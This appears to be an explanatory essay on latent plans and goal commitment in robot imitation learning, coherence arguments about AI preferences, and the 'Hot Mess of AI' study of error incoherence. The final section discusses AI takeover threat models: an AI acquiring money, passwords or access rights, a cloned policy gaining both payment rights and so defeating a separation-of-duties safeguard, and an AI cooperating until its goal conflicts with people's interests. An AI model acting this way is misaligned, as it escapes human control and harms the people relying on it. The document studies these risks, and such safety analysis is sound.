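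When the robot acts, the program discards the recognition encoder. The proposal encoder takes the current state and the user's goal, and the program draws one plan. The policy keeps this plan for 32 steps, about one second at 30 actions per second, and then the program draws another. Unlike an action chunk, the plan doesn't fix the movements. The policy gets a new observation at each step and can adjust its grip while still doing the task the same way.

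### Results with and without plans

*Learning Latent Plans from Play Data* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019), a workshop version of the work, compared Play-LMP with the same goal-conditioned cloning without plans. Both learned from about three hours of play and received the exact positions of the objects instead of images. The paper also compared them with 18 separate cloned policies, each trained on 100 expert demonstrations of one task.

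| Success on 18 tasks (percent) | Usual starting position | Arm moved by about 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Play-LMP | 85.5 | 78.8 |
| Goal-conditioned cloning without plans | 77.9 | 68.3 |
| Separate clone for each task | 70.3 | 23.2 |

Plans therefore added 7.6 points in the usual setting, and the rest of the lead over the separate clones came from the play recordings. Play-LMP still reached 71.8 percent with only 30 minutes of play.

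Two later groups tested Play-LMP on other tasks and found that it did worse than cloning without plans. Chen, Bahl and Pathak (2023) gave the goals as written instructions in *PlayFusion*, whose own method also learns from play.

| Success rate (percent) | Play-LMP | Goal-conditioned cloning |
|---|---|---|
| CALVIN A (simulated table) | 19.9 | 23.2 |
| CALVIN B | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Simulated kitchen A | 1.9 | 38.0 |
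| Simulated kitchen B | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| Ravens (simulated tabletop) | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Cui and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated kitchen, where Play-LMP completed 0.04 of four tasks on average and cloning without plans completed 0.74. They suggest that Play-LMP's plans, which cover about 30 steps, are too short for long tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because a policy with useless plans should do about as well as one without plans. Scores near zero suggest either that the plans did harm, perhaps because those drawn at run time didn't resemble those from training, or that training failed. Both groups ran Play-LMP as a rival to their own methods, so their results may not show its best performance.

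### How long a plan lasts

A plan alone can keep the policy on one route only until the next plan is drawn. Suppose that both ends of the 1,000-cell corridor lead to the yard and that the proposal encoder gets only the current cell and the goal. Starting from the middle, a clone that draws a new direction every 32 steps walks straight out in only about 1 percent of runs. The share rises to 30 percent with 100-step plans, 75 percent with 250-step plans and 100 percent with 500-step plans.

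Redrawing the plan does less harm when the policy's route is clear from the state. If an arm is already reaching over the top of a drawer, the proposal encoder should produce only plans that continue from there. Play-LMP's test tasks also took only about three seconds, so a typical attempt used around three plans.

It is doubtful that a one-second plan is an intention. Lynch and colleagues mapped the plans inferred from 512 random windows and from demonstrations of the tasks. Plans for drawer tasks fell in one region and plans for button tasks in another, although training used no task labels, so the plans captured what the arm was doing. But a Play-LMP plan lacks the stability that Bratman expects of an intention. It ends after 32 steps whether or not anything has changed, and the proposal encoder doesn't receive the old plan when it proposes the next one.

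At the other extreme, Yang's policy in *ElevateHead* commits for the whole episode. It has to recognize when there is a choice to commit to. An early design divided the entropy of the options by its maximum for that number of options, and the policy committed if the ratio was above 0.5. If two routes are equally likely and the method finds only those two, the ratio is 1. If it splits the data into eight groups and the same two routes have all the probability, the ratio falls to 1/3 and the policy doesn't commit, although the choice hasn't changed. Yang replaced the ratio with the effective number of options, which is 2 in both cases. This reduced the problem on a controlled task but fell short of Yang's target on a stacking task.

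### Plans that the policy ignores

A policy can learn to predict actions without using its plan, a failure called posterior collapse. This is more likely when the policy remembers earlier steps, as Play-LMP's recurrent network does. In the corridor, such a policy can infer the direction from the first step and predict the rest without a plan. Its total loss is 0.69, the same as with a plan when β = 1, so training doesn't favor using the plan. A smaller β reduces the penalty for using the plan, and Lynch and colleagues report that setting β below 1 was enough to prevent collapse.

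Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a widely used robot learning method, also has a latent variable for differences between demonstrators. When the robot acts, ACT sets this variable to its average value instead of sampling it (*Smooth Action Chunking Via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning*, 2026). The robot therefore gets the same latent plan every time, which removes one source of wavering but also the choice between styles.

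*The Latent That Never Was* (2026), a re-examination of ACT, explains what happens if the network ignores the variable. ACT predicts 100 successive actions for 14 joints and minimizes the absolute error, so its best prediction for each joint at each step is the median of the recorded values. In the earlier road divider example, where 70 percent of drivers go right, the median is a full turn to the right, so the car avoids the divider every time. Medians aren't always safe, though. If three equally common grips set two joints to (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), the medians are (0, 0), a grip that nobody used.

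The size of the divergence gives a partial test for collapse. The average divergence is at least as large as the information the plan contains about the window beyond what the first state and the goal reveal. A plan needs 0.69 nats of information to identify which of two equally common routes a person took, so if the average divergence is lower, the plan can't do this reliably. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* labels each demonstrated action with its strategy, so a tester could check for collapse more directly by measuring how well the latent variable predicts that label.

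*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes another remedy, a 2017 method by Hausman and colleagues that draws a hidden intention and rewards the policy for behaving in ways that reveal which one was drawn. The policy's behavior then has to depend on the intention. But the intentions it learns need not match the differences between the people in the recordings, since any recognizable difference in behavior satisfies the reward.

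### Plans that contain luck

A large divergence doesn't prove that a plan describes a choice. The recognition encoder takes everything that happened in the window as input, including events that the demonstrator didn't control, and the divergence penalizes unpredictable events and unpredictable choices equally.

*Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a driver at a traffic light. The light is red half of the time, and the driver always obeys it. The encoder can record "stop" or "go" as the plan, and the policy can then predict every action perfectly by following the plan and ignoring the light. On the road, the program draws the plan before the light's color is known, so the car drives through half of the red lights, although no driver in the recordings did so.

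A better plan would record only whether the driver pays attention. If drivers ignore the light 5 percent of the time, the program draws "ignore the light" 5 percent of the time, and the car makes this mistake as often as people do. Both kinds of plan predict the training data perfectly, so their action loss is the same. Igl and colleagues prove that if a plan contains information about the action that the state also provides, and the policy relies on the plan for it, the policy responds less to its surroundings than the demonstrators did.

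Their remedy is to train the policy partly on plans sampled without seeing the future. No recording matches such a plan, so a second network judges the result by trying to tell the policy's driving from human driving. A car that follows a "go" plan through a red light is easy to tell from a human driver, so the policy learns to ignore that part of the plan. They tested this on 487,000 nine-second recordings of real traffic, with one plan per recording.

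| | Segments with a collision (percent) | Distance from the recorded path, best of 16 runs (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.2 | – |
| No plans | 5.4 | 1.34 |
| Plans, without the remedy | 35.1 | 1.12 |
| Plans, with the remedy | 4.2 | 1.12 |

A tester could easily miss the problem, as the third row shows. The best of the flawed policy's 16 attempts came as close to the recorded path as the corrected policy's best, because one of its plans usually happened to fit the traffic. The flawed policy crashed when its plan didn't fit. The last row's figures are for plans chosen from a discrete set, but continuous plans gave almost the same results.

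Play-LMP has the same weakness in principle. It was tested on a simulated desk with little that could move by itself, so the tests wouldn't have exposed the problem. A robot trained on play recorded around other people could easily learn plans that include what those people happened to do.

### Discrete behavior codes

Play-LMP's proposal encoder outputs a normal distribution with a single peak, which Lynch and colleagues acknowledge may be too simple. If the two ways of opening a drawer correspond to plans at −1 and +1, a normal distribution fitted to them is centered at 0, and 38 percent of its samples are closer to 0 than to either plan. The policy may never have trained on plans near 0. The encoders can avoid this by arranging the plans so that there is no gap between them, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

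Discrete codes prevent a policy from using a plan that falls between two codes. Chen and colleagues' PlayFusion keeps two lists of codes, one for written instructions and one inside the network that generates actions from noise, and replaces each internal vector with the nearest code in the relevant list. It succeeded on 45.2 percent of CALVIN A tasks and 58.7 percent of CALVIN B tasks, about twice the rates for cloning without plans. The improvement may come from the noise-based generation rather than the codes. The instruction stays fixed for the whole task, but the network looks up the behavior code again each time it generates actions, so the code commits the policy to a route for at most one action chunk. Cui and colleagues' policy also uses discrete groups of actions and chooses a group at every step.

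*ELMO* (2026) places a plan vector at the start of each action chunk and lets the chunk length vary. It compares its plans with those of two other recent models, including MINT, which predicts codes at several levels of detail and uses the coarsest code for the intention. The comparison trains simple classifiers on each model's plans and uses the raw actions of a 16-step chunk as a reference. If classifiers do no better with a plan than with the raw actions, the plan may be only a compressed copy of those actions.

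### Intentions that change by learned rules

Seo and Unhelkar's IDIL learns from the recordings a rule for how intents change, and uses it to decide when a plan ends. This is less crude than using a timer. In the corridor, IDIL would learn that people never change direction, so the policy would keep its first intent until it left. If people abandoned an intent with probability 0.05 at each step, the policy would keep each one for 20 steps on average.

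IDIL updates its policy by treating the intent as part of the state, and its rule for choosing intents by treating that choice as an action. Both updates can then use ordinary imitation learning.

Their clearest test has an agent visit several landmarks in an empty square, in any order. The agent observes only its position. It earns 10 points for each new landmark and loses 0.1 for each step. The scripted expert repeatedly picks an unvisited landmark at random and goes to it. The comparison included IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method without intents, and Option-GAIL, which learns options. An option is a small policy that an agent follows until the option's own stopping rule ends it.

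| Average reward | Expert | IQ-Learn | Option-GAIL | IDIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 landmarks | 15.2 | −2.6 | −10.5 | 16.2 |
| 3 landmarks | 22.3 | 6.1 | −11.3 | 20.6 |
| 4 landmarks | 29.1 | −8.7 | −13.3 | 13.6 |
| 5 landmarks | 40.1 | −10.9 | −12.9 | 27.9 |

IDIL may fall short with four and five landmarks partly because the current position and the previous intent don't show which other landmarks the agent has already visited. When Seo and Unhelkar supplied the true intents for a fifth of the recordings, the scores rose to 24.6 with four landmarks and 32.8 with five.

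Seo and Unhelkar blame Option-GAIL's poor results on the instability of its training, in which a second network tries to tell its behavior from the expert's, so the results don't show that options are a bad idea. Option-GAIL did much better in a simulated task where a four-legged robot pushes a block, scoring 98.9 to the expert's 116.6. IDIL scored 117.1 on that task, and IQ-Learn scored nearly the same, 116.6.

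IDIL's advantage also disappeared on the one task with human demonstrations, a game in which two partners carry boxes to a truck. IQ-Learn scored −65.6, IDIL −68.3 and the people −67.6. The state in that game includes the boxes' locations, which track progress as the log count does in the building game. Modeling intents still let IDIL correctly infer what a player was doing at 60 percent of steps, compared with 20 percent for random guesses. In the scripted test with three landmarks, it was right 93 percent of the time. All these methods except plain cloning also trained by acting in the environment, for up to six million steps, which isn't possible with only a fixed collection of recordings.

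IDIL's rule depends only on the last intention, so it can't represent someone who gives up after the third setback. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a recurrent network that reads the recording so far and assigns weights to a fixed number of intentions. They tested it on a simulated walker that heads for a corner and may abandon it after hitting barriers. The walker's chance of switching rises from 15 percent after one barrier to 45 percent after three. The model's estimate of the walker's intention followed the hidden count of barriers and changed sharply after repeated hits. A model whose switches depend only on the last intention explained the walker's moves almost as well but was worse at recovering what the walker valued after giving up.

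The model also separated the movements of ten thirsty mice in a dark maze into seeking water, going home and exploring. In recordings of people controlling robot arms, it found phases of approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. These phases are steps within one task, so they don't show that the model can separate people with conflicting goals.

In the maze experiment, Sheng and colleagues penalized rapid changes of intention, so the length of each segment partly reflects their settings. In the walker and maze experiments, the network also received the action that the model then had to explain, so the model's scores measure how well the intentions account for a finished recording, not how well they predict the next move. The method doesn't produce a policy, but Sheng and colleagues suggest that others could use its segments to train one.

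### A video as the instruction

Lynch and colleagues note that a single goal state can't express an instruction such as "open the drawer slowly". They suggest that the recognition encoder, which Play-LMP discards after training, could read a whole demonstration and pass its plan to the policy. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GROOT*, built a Minecraft agent that works much like this. During training, one encoder reads a whole clip of play and summarizes it as a goal, and a second reads only the past. The loss again combines action prediction with the divergence between the two encoders' outputs. To use the agent, a person supplies a reference clip. The agent follows the summary of that clip, without drawing a new plan, until the person replaces it.

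People compared pairs of videos from different agents on 30 tasks. GROOT was rated 150 points higher than STEVE-1, which amounts to winning about 70 percent of comparisons. GROOT's advantage was largest in building and tool use, where the steps matter as well as the result, but STEVE-1 was better at crafting.

A search for diamonds tested whether the agent could stay with an instruction for thousands of steps. Diamonds lie within a narrow range of depths, so the agent received a clip of someone digging down, then one of someone tunneling horizontally. GROOT held its depth for a long time and found diamonds in 4 of 25 runs. STEVE-1 found none in 25 because it soon drifted down to the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world. Four successes are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the difference in depth fits Cai and colleagues' explanation that a future state doesn't specify how to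 reach it.

The divergence term also helped GROOT collect twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood, but it made little difference to using a bow. Cai and colleagues think the term helps the agent carry skills over to new terrain. They also found that GROOT was sensitive to the choice of reference clip, since its summary of a clip may not match what the person meant the clip to show.

A single clip can contain two goals. Cai and colleagues joined footage of chopping trees to footage of hunting animals and gave it to GROOT as one instruction. GROOT collected wood in a forest and hunted on a plain, each at about 60 percent of the rate it reached with a clip of that activity alone, so the surroundings determined which goal it pursued. A clearing with both trees and animals would be a harder test of whether GROOT commits to one goal, because the instruction would allow either at every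 step.

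## What coherence means for an agent that changes goals

Most people would call a Minecraft agent incoherent if it chopped half a tree, chased a sheep and then wandered back to the tree. Researchers use "coherent" in several senses. It can mean that an agent keeps to one goal over time. It can also mean that the agent's preferences can't be exploited, so no series of trades leaves it worse off by its own standards. In recent work on language models, it means that an agent's mistakes are the same each time it attempts a task.

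One of these properties can hold without another. Suppose someone asks walkers in the five-cell corridor to leave by exit 4, and each step costs a dollar.

| Walker | Keeps to one goal | Never pays to undo its own steps | Same result on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin to pick an exit, then walks straight out | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steps right, then left, until its money runs out | No | No | Yes |
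| Stays in its cell and refuses to pay | No | Yes | Yes |

The walker that stays put might still have a goal, such as saving money. This ambiguity makes it harder to infer goals from coherence.

### The money pump

The usual argument for consistent preferences imagines an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. It has spent $150 and is back where it started. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who uses examples like this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, draws a conclusion about advanced AI from them. The argument has five steps:

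1. The agent prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, each strongly enough to pay for the move.
2. It also values the money.
3. After three moves it has lost money and gained nothing, so staying put would have been better by its own standards.
4. Optimization that is strong and general enough will remove losses that are this easy to spot.
5. An agent with no such losses behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility.

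The last step relies on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern about choices between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached. An agent's choices fit some utility function exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. They must be complete (the agent ranks any two lotteries or is indifferent between them) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change their order. No outcome may be so good or bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. The money pump, which involves losing money through trades, is a separate argument that capable agents will meet these conditions.

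An agent that keeps redrawing its goal at random is easy to turn into a money pump. Suppose it holds a ticket to one of two exits, and before each offer it tosses a coin to decide which exit it wants. Whenever the ticket is for the wrong exit, it pays $1 to swap. Each toss has a one-half chance of requiring a swap, so after 100 offers it has spent $50 on average. If it had refused every offer until the last and then swapped if necessary, it would have ended with the same ticket and spent 50 cents on average. Whatever the tosses, this would never have cost more than swapping each time.

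At any one moment, though, this agent's preferences are not circular. It wants either the right exit or the left exit, and it pays a fair price for what it wants. It loses only over time, so the argument must also assume that a capable agent will look after its later selves or at least anticipate them.

The step about optimization is also doubtful for a cloned policy. In the corridor with tolls, the memoryless clone pays for steps that it then undoes, but it pays the same on average as people do when it starts where they did, so cloning doesn't penalize the reversals. Training the policy to minimize tolls would remove the reversals. The policy would then walk to the nearest exit, paying $1.33 on average, but it would no longer imitate the people who cross the whole corridor.

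### Does a capable agent need a single goal?

Rohin Shah accepts that coherent agents maximize some utility function, but argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this tells us little, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. One can assign the highest utility to the history in which the agent does exactly what it did, and lower utility to every other history. The agent that dithers in the corridor is then a perfect maximizer. A clone that acts at random maximizes a function that gives every history the same utility, since all its options are equally good. Because not all behavior is goal-directed, maximizing some utility function can't be enough to make an agent goal-directed.

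The trick works because the utility function covers whole histories. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, also considers utility functions that cover only states of the world at a single moment. With such a function, paying to travel in a circle does look like a mistake, because the agent ends in the state where it began. Ngo raises three problems with this version.

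No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences at one moment, so an agent that wants the right exit now and the left exit a minute later violates none of its conditions. Ngo still expects very capable AI systems to keep their goals, because an agent that is better at achieving its goals has more to lose if they change.

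The restriction to states also rules out some sensible goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the final state of the world wouldn't show whether that happened. The earlier task of leaving by the exit one first stepped toward is similar, because the final cell doesn't show where the walker first stepped.

Finally, the traveler never returns to exactly the same state, since by the end of the trip it is older and has new memories. We ignore such differences because we don't think they matter, but an agent could care about them without violating any theorem. Whether a trip was circular therefore depends on which features of the world the observer considers important. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behavior and prefers to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment. Ngo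 says in a later note on the post that he is no longer confident in its exact definitions but remains confident in its general argument.

These objections defeat the claim that capable agents must have a single lasting goal, but they don't show that having one brings no advantage. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence arguments describe a pressure on agents, even if they don't rule out any behavior. An agent that wants several things and keeps undoing its own work can get more of all of them by becoming more consistent. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, agents that make this change end up "less conflicted".

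How strongly a policy is pushed toward coherence depends on its training. Unlike the cloned policy it started from, the Minecraft agent that Baker and colleagues trained with rewards worked steadily toward a diamond pickaxe. Wandering reduced the reward the agent could earn from later steps. Cloning only trains a policy to match the recordings, including any wandering in them.

### Preferences with gaps

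Completeness is an especially poor fit for a mixture of goals. Station drivers and hospital drivers all like to save money, but as a group they have no ranking of the two destinations. An agent that inherited this gap would prefer a station ticket plus $1 to a station ticket alone, but would have no preference between either of these and a hospital ticket. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between the two tickets would prefer the station ticket once $1 was added to it.

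The gap seems to allow a money pump. The agent swaps a station ticket and a dollar for a hospital ticket, then swaps the hospital ticket for a station ticket alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar.

Defenders of incomplete preferences, such as the philosopher Elliott Thornley, answer that the agent need not make both swaps. It can follow the rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the station ticket and the dollar, it would refuse the station ticket alone and keep the hospital ticket. If the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backward from the last one, and has transitive preferences where it has any, this rule protects it from every pump of this kind and never makes it act against a preference. So an agent can lack a utility function and still be safe from exploitation.

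The rule requires memory, because the choices of a Markov policy that holds a hospital ticket cannot depend on what it gave up for the ticket unless the current state records the trade. Memory therefore protects an agent with several goals from exploitation, much as it keeps a clone on course in the corridor.

### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, pictures an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee ordering pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Each pizza gets one score per member: plain cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), and both toppings (1, 1). The committee accepts a swap only if neither score falls and at least one rises. It will go from cheese to pepperoni and from pepperoni to both, but it never swaps pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. Wentworth shows that any set of preferences without cycles,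 over a finite number of options, matches some committee of this kind, though it may need many members.

A committee with vetoes behaves quite differently from a clone that draws a goal at random. The earlier ticket game illustrates this when one committee member wants the left exit and another wants the right.

| Agent | Average payment over 100 offers |
|---|---|
| Committee with vetoes | $0 |
| Draws a goal once and keeps it | $0.50 |
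| Redraws its goal before every offer | $50 |

The committee rejects any change that harms one of its goals. The clone acts for one step on whichever goal comes up, even if that harms the others. In the building game, a clone with enough logs for a boat may start one and use up wood it needs for a house. A patient committee would keep chopping until it had enough for both.

The vetoes that protect the committee from exploitation can also make it useless as an assistant. In the middle cell of the corridor, every step brings one exit closer and the other further away, so one member or another vetoes every move and the committee stands still.

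People in the corridor get past this point because they have already settled on an exit. Wentworth's model can represent that with hidden state. In one example, a traveler prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. "In New York" is then two states that look alike from outside, and the traveler can't trade one for the other. Similarly, "in cell 2, heading right" and "in cell 2, heading left" are different states for a person. A Markov clone receives only the cell as input, but adding memory or a latent plan restores the distinction.

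Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such committees are. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author, David, argue that the members would do better by making a deal. They give themselves these tastes in pizza:

| Pizza | David's score | John's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they agree to give up both vetoes. They can then go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, which raises each of their scores by 1. But one of the two moves might come up more often than the other, which would be unfair to one of them. So they lift each veto at random, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. If this turns 10 percent of all outcomes from mushroom into pepperoni,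 each gains 0.1 points on average.

Wentworth and David conclude that a committee has a reason to turn itself into a single agent with complete preferences. They acknowledge gaps in the argument. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no odds that suit both. A pizza that is only good for trading can also change in value over time. And the members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and David made the argument partly because it conflicts with Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down.

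The contract involves chance only once, when the members sign it, and after that the committee acts on fixed preferences. A person who tosses a coin to choose an exit and then walks there does the same. An agent can therefore choose at random and still be coherent, in the sense of not wasting money. The clone wastes money because it keeps drawing again. We also can't expect a clone to reach such a deal by itself. The goals in the mixture formula are weights on different people's habits and can't bargain with each other, and the cloning objective doesn't reward the network for sticking to an earlier draw.

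### Error incoherence

The arguments about money pumps concern what an ideal agent would do. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead measured how existing AI systems fail. They gave a system the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error of its average result, and variance is the scatter of individual results around that average. They then computed

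$$\text{error incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

A value of 0 means the system always fails in the same way, and a value of 1 means its average result is right and all of its error is variation around that average.

Suppose a system writes a program many times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If the system passes with probability p, its average error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p).

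| Pass rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a single test of this kind, error incoherence equals the pass rate. A system that nearly always passes therefore has the most incoherent errors, because its rare failures are exceptions to what it usually does. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error, so the questions with the largest errors count most.

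The experiments used models from mid-2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software, checked by unit tests (SWE-bench), and questions about the models' own attitudes, such as whether they would accept being switched off. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

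Hägele and colleagues' clearest result was that errors were more incoherent on questions the models reasoned about for longer, and on software repairs that took more actions. Questions that take more reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more and those with less reasoning than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. Setting the models to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

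As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. Clearer evidence of incoherence came from a small survey in which some people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

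Hägele and colleagues trained networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to copy an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network predicted the next step from the current position alone, so it was a Markov policy. Larger networks came closer to the right point on average, but the scatter of their end points shrank more slowly. Since the optimizer had only one goal, mixed goals can't be the only source of this kind of incoherence. The scatter was across 4,096 different starting points, not repeated attempts from the same one, because the networks always chose their most probable output and so always reached the same end from a given start.

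Averaging several answers reduced their variance, as theory predicts. In the example with a 90 percent pass rate, averaging nine attempts would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and error incoherence from 90 to 50 percent. Averaging works for answers to questions, but Hägele and colleagues note that it is often impractical for actions because they can't be undone.

### What the measure misses

Error incoherence doesn't distinguish a steady walker from one that keeps changing direction. Suppose a user wants exit 4 and the walk starts in the middle cell. People who toss a coin and walk straight out reach exit 4 half the time. The memoryless clone also reaches it half the time, even though it keeps turning back. Both have an error incoherence of 50 percent.

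The result changes if the score is the time taken and the target is two steps. People make no error. The clone takes 2/3 of a step too long on average, which gives a squared bias of 4/9, and its variance is 16/9, so its error incoherence is 80 percent. The measure reflects the reversals only if the score depends on them, and a pass-or-fail score at the end usually doesn't.

A system could pick a wrong goal at random at the start of each run and pursue only that goal until the end. Its failures would vary between runs, but each would come from pursuing a stable goal. This is a problem for the study's boldest conclusion, that advanced systems will probably fail "in inconsistent ways that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal".

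*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, mainly objects that the study defines "incoherence" technically and then draws conclusions that rely on the everyday meaning. Under the technical definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 almost never errs, yet at least 99.9 percent of its error counts as incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. The post also disputes the emphasis on size, noting that in most of the experiments larger models were equally or less incoherent than smaller ones. For the Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

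Other critics accept the link between long reasoning and scattered errors but doubt the explanation. A short argument may support only one answer to a question, while a long one can be made to support several, so anyone who reasoned at length about that question would give more varied answers. The split at the median doesn't rule this out, since it compares short and long attempts at the same question. A model may also reason longer on the attempts where it is unsure, so that its uncertainty causes both the length and the scatter. The data don't distinguish these explanations from the idea that long reasoning itself scatters a model's errors.

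*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the single score covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The corridor example fits this view, since a policy that tosses a coin once at the start can get the same score as one that tosses a coin at every step.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the blog post about the study had been hasty and in parts sloppy, and apologized for it. The team revised the post to make clear that the measure covers only the make-up of a model's errors, not how many errors it makes or how consistent its successful runs are. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR website still uses the phrase "an AI's incoherence on a task", while the current paper has "error-incoherence". In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence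 and error incoherence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein defended the substance, arguing that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent and that the effect of length is very robust.

The new wording settles the dispute about the name but not the one about what causes the scatter. Another member of the team suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and listed as a separate property whether the errors within a single run resemble one another, which the study hadn't measured. That property is more informative for a policy cloned from people with conflicting goals. A car that misses the station because it drove steadily to the hospital makes the same error at every junction, while a car that picks a new destination at each junction makes a different error each time.

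## Does incoherence make an agent safer?

Some researchers find incoherence reassuring, because an agent that can't stick to building a house probably can't stick to a long crime either. They are responding to the familiar worry that a very capable AI system with a slightly wrong goal might gather money and power, which help with almost any goal, and end up taking control from people. To do that, it would have to pursue its goal consistently for a long time.

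Sohl-Dickstein, who later worked on the study of error incoherence, argued in 2023 that people who worry about this assume such consistency without testing it. Humans, the smartest creatures we know of, change their goals and undermine their own plans all the time. Sohl-Dickstein therefore expected AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than takeovers, and thought incoherence would at least give people warning, because an incoherent AI would visibly misbehave at every stage of its development. An AI that steadily pursued a subtly wrong goal might instead cooperate until that goal conflicted with people's interests.

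Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that a machine can push toward a goal without taking every opportunity to reach it, and calls such machines pseudo-agents. A utility maximizer, by contrast, has a reason to control anything that affects its goal. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", that together tidy a house. This machine would never look for a new way to tidy, and nothing would push it to become more consistent. A cloned Markov policy is a machine of this kind.

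For a policy cloned from people with conflicting aims, these ideas combine into an argument with four premises:

1. The policy has no lasting goal.
2. Without a lasting goal, it can't carry out a long harmful plan.
3. It will stay this way as it becomes more capable.
4. The gain in safety outweighs the loss of predictability.

### Steps that mixing leaves intact

A memoryless clone has no lasting goal of its own, but it still takes steps that serve many of the goals of the people it imitates. Some of these are steps people worry about, such as acquiring money, passwords or access rights, which help with nearly any project. The items the Minecraft clone took from village chests could be useful to both a boat builder and a house builder.

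However, a clone takes these steps only as often as the people it imitates did. It doesn't open a chest because the contents would be useful, and it won't open more chests when it needs more. A maximizer with a use for everything would empty every chest it could reach. As long as the clone stays in situations covered by the recordings, it should acquire about as much as those people did on average.

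The average can hide dangerous combinations, though. Suppose a company lets some employees create payments and others approve them, so that nobody can do both. Each new user sees two screens in turn, each offering one of these rights. Half the employees accept only the first right and half accept only the second. If the second screen doesn't show what the user chose on the first, a memoryless clone trained on recordings of these employees accepts each right with probability 1/2. A quarter of its runs end with both rights, which no employee ever had. The clone would still have to make a bad payment to do any harm, but mixing the employees' behavior has defeated a safeguard that worked on every one of them.

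### Harm without a long plan

Frequent goal switching protects against some harms, mainly those that take many steps. Suppose a harmful plan takes 500 steps, and at each step the agent has a 1 percent chance of dropping it for good. The agent finishes with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. With the same chance of dropping the plan, a one-step plan succeeds 99 percent of the time. Incoherence therefore offers little protection against harms like deleting a database or steering into oncoming traffic, which take one step or very few.

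The protection also weakens as more copies of the agent run. If 1,000 copies start the 500-step plan, about seven finish it. The calculation also treats an abandoned plan as lost, but another copy may find a half-written program in a folder and continue it, just as a clone that returns to a half-built wall may continue building.

An agent with no harmful goal can still cause harm by switching away from a good one. A robot that switches goals while carrying a pan of hot oil is more dangerous than one that finishes the job. Hägele and colleagues, who expect failures of this kind, imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

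Humans and human organizations also show that an agent can be incoherent and still very powerful. People often change their minds, yet the survival of gorillas depends on what people do. A parliament that reverses its policies every few years can still start a war, partly because its staff, budgets and written plans keep projects going when its goals change.

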